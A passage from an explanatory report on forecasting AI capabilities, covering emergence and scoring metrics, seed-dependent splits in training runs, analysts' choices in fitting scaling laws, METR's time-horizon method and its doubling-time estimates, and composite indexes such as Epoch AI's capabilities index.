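Some of those bends look like the sudden jumps that started the debate about emergence. On four of the 12 tests that Du and colleagues used (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores were no better than guessing until training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models of all three sizes started to improve at the same loss. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this training data and this way of splitting text into tokens.

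According to the mirage argument, pass-or-fail scoring causes such jumps, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. Like accuracy, the probability of the right answer stayed flat while pretraining loss was above the threshold and rose once loss fell below it. The Brier score, however, improved even while accuracy was at chance.

They argue that this early improvement did not come from getting better at answering questions. If four options are correct equally often, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that ignores the question but gives each option 0.25 always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. That is half the first model's score, but the second model is no better at picking the right answer. Before the threshold,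 the real models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75, so a forecaster who extended that early trend would have been tracking how evenly the models spread probability across the options.

Du and colleagues think the same effect explains why switching to the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results. They calculated that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, but they assumed that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. They inferred this from how low the published values were.

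Their evidence also has gaps. They did not rescore the two mathematics tests with a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain those thresholds. Scores also rise gradually after the change at 2.2 rather than jumping, so a forecaster who has a few models past that point can extend the new trend. If all the forecaster's models fall before it, accuracy and the probability of the right answer give no warning of the change, and the Brier score is misleading.

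### Identical training runs that split into two groups

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, or average a few. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained up to 250 models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. On some tasks, the runs formed two separate groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not.

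| Task | Seeds per setting | How the runs split |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another, over longer stretches than in training | 250 | Low or high accuracy at many model sizes |
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | Low or high accuracy at many model sizes |
| MMLU, after further training of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | 80 | Near 0%, or 25% and above |
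| Turning English statements into questions | 80 | Near 0%, or near 100%, in models with six layers |

The last task shows most clearly what the groups consist of. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model must move the main verb's "does" to the front. The training questions also fitted the simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb, here "doesn't". Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and scored 100% on sentences that distinguish the two, but some learned the simpler rule and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

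For MMLU, training large models from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute. The researchers instead replaced the weights in the model's last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10% the runs split, and above 20% all scored around 25% or better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the runs no longer split at 10%. Guessing gives a score of 25%, so the split mainly separates runs that learned to answer with a valid letter from runs that did not. It is weaker evidence about whether models also acquire knowledge of the subjects suddenly.

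Zhao and colleagues then checked whether pass-or-fail scoring had created the groups. On MMLU at 10%, the distribution of negative log-likelihood (NLL) across runs still had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Among the weakest runs, NLL revealed groups that accuracy had hidden. For addition, the continuous score was the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the problems, and it also showed two groups. They used the worst token because mistakes are rare and an average over all the tokens would have obscured them. The choice of continuous metric can therefore affect whether the split is visible.

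A mean over seeds hides the split because it mixes two quantities, the share of runs that succeed and the score of a successful run. Suppose that failed runs score 0% and successful ones score 90%:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Medium | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| Large | 80% | 72% | 90% |

The mean score rises smoothly, while the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A developer who trains one medium-sized model will see 0% or 90%, not the 36% that a perfect forecast of the mean would give. A series of single runs might show a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on which group each run falls into. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced each kind of curve.

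The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly changed gradually, except between two and three layers, where a group of successful runs suddenly appeared. On the counting task, the mean fell and then rose as the models got wider. It fell because wider models succeeded less often for a while, even though the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster looking only at the mean would have concluded that the ability was getting worse.

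A few repeated runs are not enough to detect a split. If 80% of runs succeed, three runs will all succeed or all fail 52% of the time. Averaging three seeds made the Delphi forecasts much more accurate, and it is sensible when runs scatter around a single value. But when runs split, a forecaster needs to predict both the probability of success and the score if the run succeeds.

The split also limits the case for using loss as a predictor. Across the 80 MMLU runs, the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, even though the test results fell into separate groups. Models with the same data, the same design and almost the same loss could therefore differ in whether they could answer a multiple-choice question at all. Du and colleagues had very few runs of each kind, so their single curves do not rule out such splits near a threshold. But Zhao and colleagues' largest model has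 only 1.5 billion parameters, and their MMLU runs only approximate independent training. Nobody trains a leading model 80 times, so we don't know how often runs of that size would split.

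## The analyst's freedom to choose, and how to limit it

A forecaster who uses pretraining loss has to decide which text to measure it on, and a forecast of a benchmark score involves at least six other decisions of this kind. The table lists typical options.

| Choice | Typical options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | NLL of the right answer, correct-answer probability, choice-normalised probability, Brier score, pretraining loss | 5 |
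| Length adjustment | None, per token, per character | 3 |
| Averaging | Average the questions and fit one curve, or fit a curve to each question and average the forecasts | 2 |
| Curve | Power law, power law with a floor, S-shaped curve | 3 |
| Smallest models | Keep them all, or drop those near chance | 2 |
| Chance level | Leave accuracy as it is, or rescale it so that guessing scores 0 | 2 |
| Text for pretraining loss | Web pages, or computer code | 2 |

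The first five choices allow 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 180 forecasts from the same models and test. Pretraining loss doesn't involve answers, so choices about answer length don't affect it, and removing the resulting duplicates leaves 156 forecasts. The option to rescale for chance doubles the number to 312, and the option to measure the loss on a second text brings it to 336.

Training the models takes nearly all the compute. Once an evaluator has saved the probabilities that each model gives to each option, calculating another forecast takes almost no more. An analyst can therefore easily check whether a forecast depends on their choices, but can just as easily search for the combination of choices that looks best.

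### Choosing in hindsight

Suppose a forecaster backtests 20 proxies, each with a 10% chance of predicting a large model's accuracy to within one percentage point. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A paper that presents only the best proxy will make its method seem accurate to one point, but that proxy's next forecast still has only a 10% chance of being that accurate. The same effect appears with real proxies. Patel and colleagues' best single proxy ranked models less well when they had to choose it using other benchmarks.

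Picking the smoothest trend has the same problem. A score unrelated to model size has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models in order of size, so about four in 100 such scores would rise at every step by luck.

A forecaster can have this problem without comparing any metrics. Gelman and Loken (2013) explained in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers who run a single analysis can still have it if the details of that analysis depend on the data. A forecaster might plot one score, see a smooth curve and stop, but would have tried another score if the curve had been jagged. The write-up would mention only one metric, and readers would not know how many others the forecaster had been willing to try.

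Choosing the curve by how well it fits can mislead in the same way. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compares a power law with a version that levels off, using five series of results from a toy system. The version that levels off fitted the earlier part of the data better, even after a penalty for its extra constant. On the later part, which was not used for fitting, its errors were 1.8 to 22 times as large as the power law's across the five series. The data had not yet levelled off, so the extra constant had mostly fitted noise.

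### What published scaling laws leave out

Readers can only judge such choices if papers report them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, 45 of which fit a numerical scaling law. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 29 describe how they evaluated the models, and 19 provide the analysis code. Only 17 provide scores or model checkpoints, so for most of the papers an outsider could not try a different metric without retraining the models. Several papers also dropped their smallest models, early checkpoints or outliers before fitting.

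Unreported details can change a study's results substantially. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 results imply that a model ten times larger should have about 5.5 times as much training text, while the figure in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study was about ten times. Later researchers traced most of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, other training settings, and whether the parameter count included certain layers.

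Li and colleagues tested how much individual choices affect a result by varying eight of them while fitting scaling laws for loss to three sets of models. They compared the best ratio of training tokens to parameters implied by each fit. Using only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 for large compute budgets, and using only models with at least 22 gave one above 22. Leaving out the largest models also shifted the result, as did training every model at the same learning rate. Using the standard shortcut for estimating compute made no visible difference. With Kaplan's original formula, the best training set according to the fit was always one data point, whatever else the researchers changed.

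These shifts probably overstate the uncertainty in loss. Loss changes little near the best ratio, so two fits can give quite different best ratios and still predict almost the same loss. But the metric was not one of the eight choices, and Li and colleagues note that changing it can completely change a study's results.

Even full reporting would leave some ambiguity. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) kept the metric, data and formula fixed. They used the standard method to fit the usual five-constant formula for loss to four published sets of models, including Delphi and the Apple models. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

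Part of that range arises because the standard method did not find the best fit, and its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a better search would not remove the whole range. On a synthetic dataset, two curves with fitting errors both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75 in predicted compute. The ranges in predicted loss are much narrower because loss falls slowly with compute, but a forecaster who wants to know when models will reach a given level needs the compute estimate.

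### Running all the alternatives

A remedy from statistics is to run every reasonable analysis and publish all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed processing the raw data in every reasonable way and repeating the analysis on each version. They tested a claim about how fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes, and showed that the result from a single version could mislead.

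A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues developed, displays such results by sorting the estimates by size and showing the choices behind each one (*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, 2026). With the 336 forecasts, the forecaster could order the predicted accuracies from lowest to highest and mark the proxy, curve and other choices under each. If S-shaped curves produced nearly all the high forecasts, whatever the proxy, the forecaster would know to examine the choice of curve more closely.

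Someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues ask that each one be a sensible test of the question, statistically valid and not redundant. The last condition rules out, for instance, counting NLL in natural logarithms and in bits as two metrics. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* warns that analysts can also add or omit alternatives selectively, and proposes collecting alternatives from many researchers.

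AI agents may be able to do some of this work. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), one agent lists the possible choices for a study and another checks each against Simonsohn's criteria. But the agents considered a narrower range of choices than teams of human researchers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) adds that users can steer such agents' conclusions, and recommends publishing the exact prompts.

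No forecast of AI capabilities from 2025 or 2026 appears to use multiverse analysis or a specification curve by name. The nearest equivalent is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines four capability metrics, four ways of preparing the data and eight curves, for a total of 128 fits. The high-level conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data but varied by metric. Three metrics showed progress speeding up, while the fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks, showed steady progress. Several curves fit each of the first three metrics well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

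Other work varies a single step of the analysis. METR, an organisation that measures how well AI agents do long tasks, tried 11 alternatives to its usual curve of success rate against task length. These alternatives changed one model's 50% time horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% time horizon by a factor of about 2, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

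In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) did something close to a multiverse analysis, but of benchmark scores rather than forecasts. Parupudi gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups that differed in option order, prompt wording and scoring method. One of Google's Gemma 4 models scored from 31% to 89% depending on the setup. Four models came first in at least one setup, although two of them did so only once, by one and three questions.

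The results depended most on the scoring method, which either reads the answer from the model's text or picks the option with the highest probability. Parupudi calls all 26 setups equally defensible, which is debatable. Guessing scores 25% on these questions, so a setup in which a strong model scores 31% may be a bad test of that model. A forecaster who included every setup in use would get a wide range partly because of such setups.

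### A procedure for one forecast

These methods suggest the following steps for a forecaster who wants to limit the influence of hindsight.

1. Fix the target metric. The forecaster should name the test, the question format, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before fitting anything. Otherwise, a missed forecast can become a hit under a slightly different scoring rule.

2. List a few defensible alternatives in advance. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, recommends this for tests in which one language model judges the answers of others. A short list also reduces the chance that one alternative will win by luck.

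3. Choose the proxy by a backtest with an earlier cut-off. Suppose the available models range up to 10²³ FLOP. The forecaster can fit curves to models up to 10²¹, choose the proxy that best predicts accuracy at 10²², then refit and test that proxy once at 10²³. The test at 10²³ is fair only if those results played no part in the choice. The procedure must also predict the proxy's own value, since a real forecast has to. Epoch AI used a similar method, repeatedly fitting its curves to data up to some date and scoring them on later releases. It chose a six-month horizon as its main test in advance. If two proxies are nearly tied, the forecaster should keep both. Epoch AI kept every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of the trials in which it removed a little of the data.

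4. Freeze the choice. The forecaster can publish the full procedure, or a hash of it, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, did this with their main test data before evaluating any model.

5. Compare the result with a naive forecast, such as the last known score or a straight line through the last few. A simple measure is skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the naive forecast). A miss of 3 points has a skill of 0.7 if the naive forecast misses by 10 points, but −0.5 if it misses by 2.

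6. Report the spread across the defensible alternatives, with every forecast converted to the target metric. A range of Brier scores next to a range of NLLs would not show how much the forecasts disagree.

The comparison with a naive forecast in step 5 can show that a method with a low error adds little, since even a naive forecast has a low error on a curve that barely moves. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' study, forecasters saw the first 20% of a training run and predicted the rest, and the naive forecast repeated the last value. The best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had a skill of 0.62 on smooth loss curves but only 0.13 on the noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

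Analysts should also compare the spread in step 6 with how much scores vary when the method stays the same. Yorke tested a judge with eight sets of instructions and ran each set at least twice. The average scores ranged from 49.4 to 53.9, while repeating the default instructions moved the average by about one point, so most of that range reflects the instructions. But repeating the default instructions changed the outcome on 21% of individual questions. Forecasters who fit a curve to each question should therefore repeat the measurement even if the average looks stable.

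### Averages and agreement

A forecaster with several defensible metrics may want to average their forecasts. How much this helps depends on whether the metrics make the same mistakes. If n forecasts have the same typical error σ, their errors centre on zero, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

typical error of the average = σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

Averaging five forecasts, each with a typical error of 5 points, reduces the error to 2.2 points if the errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 4.6 points, and adding any number of similar metrics would not bring it below 4.5. Averaging the masking and truncation forecasts for Delphi helped only because their errors had opposite signs.

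Metrics that share inputs often produce forecasts that are wrong in the same direction. Three of the straight-line forecasts in the ten-step example agreed to within a factor of three and were all far too low, because they used the same three models and the same unsuitable type of curve. A faulty answer key or a badly trained small model can also bias every metric in the same direction.

The three metrics on which Epoch AI found faster progress are a milder case. All three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and where computers can easily check answers. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up in those fields, but Epoch AI cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

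An analyst can raise or lower the share of forecasts that support a conclusion by listing more variants of one metric, so that share is not a probability. If 300 of the 336 forecasts put a future model above 50%, it doesn't follow that the chance is 89%. Agreement among forecasts is stronger evidence when their metrics could fail for different reasons, for example when they use separate questions and models from different developers.

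## Trends in released AI agents under different scores

Most of the forecasts so far needed a model's training compute or the probabilities it gives to particular answers, and companies often keep both secret for their most capable models. Outsiders can still test a released model on tasks, score it by which ones it completes, and extrapolate the scores over calendar time. The release date then stands in for everything that improves models, including compute, data, training methods and the software around the model. The forecast assumes that these factors together will keep improving models at the same pace.

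### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known score of this kind is METR's time horizon, which turns pass-or-fail results into a continuous metric. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each agent attempts each task six times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR also pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and note that 29% of them lacked usable human times, so METR relied on an expert's figure for those.

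METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results:

success(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% time horizon, because success is 1/2 when t equals h. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

horizon(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of h has an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes when β is 0.8 but only 12 minutes when β is 0.6. METR also counts similar tasks for less, dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

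A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human professionals, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The professionals were new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

### A shrinking doubling time

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best public model then had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The current estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months (110 days), with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with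 checkable answers.

The forecast depends heavily on whether it uses the original or the current doubling rate. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, which is 9 months at the current rate and 18 at the original one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, which is 22 months at the current rate and 43 at the original one.

Both calculations assume exponential growth. METR compared an exponential trend with a straight line and a hyperbola for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It has not fitted a trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

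### What changes the estimate

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on choices made in the analysis, focusing mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. Several other choices changed that horizon about as much as the choice of curve did. The table gives METR's results for Opus 4.6. Two of the 80% figures are calculated from the percentage changes METR published.

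| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

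In the second row, oddly, better results on easy tasks shorten the 50% horizon by a quarter. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take a person a few minutes, and METR's curve assigns almost no probability to such failures by a strong agent. The curve can fit them only by becoming shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon, especially since the test set had no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve at that end.

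The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on four of them in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The gain may well be real, but a few tasks can change the result substantially. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

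A separate correction addresses noise in the human task times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With noise like this, the longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates. METR simulated extra noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction in the horizon between 0% and 60%.

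Removing the weights for similar tasks, or leaving out very short tasks, changed the horizons by less than 10%. The horizons also changed only modestly when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks that January, generally staying within the old confidence intervals. By May, however, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the revised set, which is why the November estimate needed harder tasks.

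At the current rate, the gap between the longest and shortest 50% horizons in the table, a factor of 2.2, equals about four months of progress. An error that affects every model equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern after carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final estimates. Including people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them by a factor of 2.3, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check did not test whether METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short relative to the others and make the slope wrong too.

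An error that affects only the newest models also changes the slope of the trend, and the effect is larger over shorter periods. METR's correction barely changed 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, but it implies a 36% reduction for Opus 4.6. If a trend shows tenfold growth over one year and the last horizon is then reduced by 36%, growth falls to 6.4-fold and the doubling time rises from 3.6 to 4.5 months.

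METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, shared by 26 AI systems, that converts human time to difficulty. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's assumption elsewhere, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new method also predicted held-out results better.

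Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit for each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling adds only 0.2, and that models gain one unit of ability every four months. Their horizon would go from 2 to 30 minutes in about three months, then take almost 16 months to grow fifteenfold again. A forecaster who looked only at horizons would report a sharp slowdown, even though ability rose steadily. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth, but they advise readers to check the conversion curve whenever a test set grows to include longer tasks.

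### Asking for more than 50%

Someone who hands work to an agent may need it to succeed far more often than half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to convert between success rates. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

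success(t) = (1/2)^(t / h)

horizon(p) = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For 80% success the multiplier is 0.223 / 0.693, or 0.32. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length log₂(1 / 0.32) = 1.6 doublings, or about six months, after the 50% horizon. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
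|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 34 months |

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the model gives 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the model gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, while METR's usual method gives about 1 hour 10 minutes. The METR figure is a tenth of the 50% horizon, which means the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by a year instead of six months.

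Part of the discrepancy for Opus 4.6 comes from the shallow curve. After METR corrected for errors in human times, the model's 80% horizon was 17% to 20% of its 50% horizon under four different curves. With those ratios, the delay is eight or nine months, which seems a better working figure than six or twelve.

The estimated time horizon at 99% success depends mostly on the choice of curve. Starting from a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, Ord's model puts the 99% horizon at about 10 minutes. METR's curve, with the slope implied by Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, puts it at about 19 seconds. METR publishes neither number. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

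Whether agents are becoming more reliable relative to their 50% horizon also depends on the curve fitted to the data. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* analyzes 18 models released from March 2023 to December 2025 and compares METR's curve with an "isotonic" fit, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. With METR's curve, the horizon doubles every 121 days at both success rates. With the isotonic fit, it doubles every 130 days at 50% and every 111 days at 80%, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would shrink by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The isotonic fit did slightly better on held-out data, but the small difference could easily be noise.

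### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

The short 80% horizons led Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant failure rate. In 2026, after others had fitted more flexible curves, he concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Ruiqi Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the horizon data cannot support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern.

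Suppose that half the tasks of every length carry a failure rate of 0.1 per hour and the other half a rate of 1 per hour. The agent's average success rate is

success(t) = ½ e^(−0.1t) + ½ e^(−t)

This mixture reaches 80% success at 26 minutes and 50% at 1 hour 48 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 0.32. The risk of failure is constant within each task, but it seems to decline because attempts at the hard tasks fail early, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form with an 80% horizon at or below a quarter of the 50% horizon could come from such a mixture. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the risk rises.

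METR's repeated runs show that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how reliably an AI agent completes them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore means something between always completing half of all two-hour tasks and completing every two-hour task half the time.

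Repeated runs can also help distinguish the explanations. If a task of length t has a constant failure rate λ, one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt) and four runs all succeed with probability e^(−4λt), the same as one run on a task four times as long. The horizon at which four runs all succeed should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, whatever the mixture of tasks. According to Zhao, an analysis of METR's data found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Within this kind of model, this suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

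The inference needs two assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Long tasks must have the same mixture of hidden difficulty as short ones, and the opening of a long task must be as hard as a short task of that length. Zhao tested the second assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, on artificial tasks whose steps a program could check. In all four, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared, so the second assumption fails, at least on tasks like these. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the longer version.

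### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Horizons can grow quickly while scores on single steps barely move. Sinha and colleagues make this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, then it completes half of all tasks with

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. This is Ord's model again, with steps in place of minutes.

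| Accuracy per step | 50% horizon | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 99% | 90% |

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, which is the change from the second row to the third. In that year, scores would rise by 0.9 percentage points on single steps, 9 points on 10-step tasks and more than 50 points on 100-step tasks. Someone who tracked only single-step accuracy would think progress had nearly stopped.

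The formula is less useful for forecasting than for explaining. Near 100%, tiny errors in p become large errors in n. An agent with 99.8% accuracy has a horizon of 346 steps, half that of an agent with 99.9%. In a 1,000-step test, the first would make about two mistakes and the second about one, so an evaluator would need many thousands of steps to tell them apart. In Zhao's experiments, accuracy measured on short tasks would also have been too high for the same steps in longer ones. Agents that notice and repair their mistakes would do better than the formula implies.

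### Composite indexes

A composite index combines many benchmarks in one score, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues took this approach in 2024 when they proposed observational scaling laws, using public models from many developers. They extracted a few underlying capabilities from the models' benchmark scores, related those to compute within each family of models, and used them to predict performance on more complex tasks. Forecasters who use this method don't have to train any models, but they must know how much compute was used to train existing ones.

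The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) requires only test results and release dates. Like METR's method, it estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, but it does not express ability in human time. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It warns that equal gains on the index need not mean equal gains in anything else. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

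Progress sped up in 2024 on both scores, but by different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizon accelerated by 40% that October. If the horizon had been doubling every 7 months, a 40% acceleration would shorten the doubling time to 5 months, and a 90% acceleration would shorten it to 3.7. After a year, the horizon would be about 5 times as long with the smaller acceleration and almost 10 times as long with the larger one. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning at the leading companies.

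The scores diverge again after that. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Its published scores fit this trend, with the record rising 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Meanwhile, the doubling time of METR's horizon seems to have kept falling, from 135 days in 2025 to about 110 in the latest estimate.

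At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. Starting from 27 hours, two years of growth at that rate would give about 1,300 hours, compared with about 2,700 at METR's rate.

The extra acceleration has at least three possible explanations. It could be real but specific to programming, where METR's tasks are concentrated and developers have trained hardest. It could reflect the scale, if an additional hour of task length has become easier for AI to gain, as Nguyen and Fithian found for lengths between 2 and 30 minutes. Or the difference may be too small to be meaningful, since METR's estimate covers later models and new tasks, and the leading ECI scores are uncertain by about plus or minus 3 points. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the 4.3-month figure deserves less trust because it depends on a conversion that dates from the index's launch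 and may no longer hold.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the steady progress on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks in its earlier comparison. First, models attempt these tasks without external tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that setting. Second, the current version has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to detect a change reliably.

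### A disputed acceleration at Anthropic

Readers can also agree on every score in a composite index and still interpret the results differently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information from the company, including results on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores on this version had risen 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz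 takes this as a sign that AI may soon drive its own improvement.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. The points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version has both a jump and a steeper slope. The difference matters for a forecast because a jump raises the level once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

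The steady rise of the public ECI is consistent with METR's finding. The index tracks the best released model from any company, so it leaves out unreleased models and may not show a speed-up at one company that is catching up with the others.

### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

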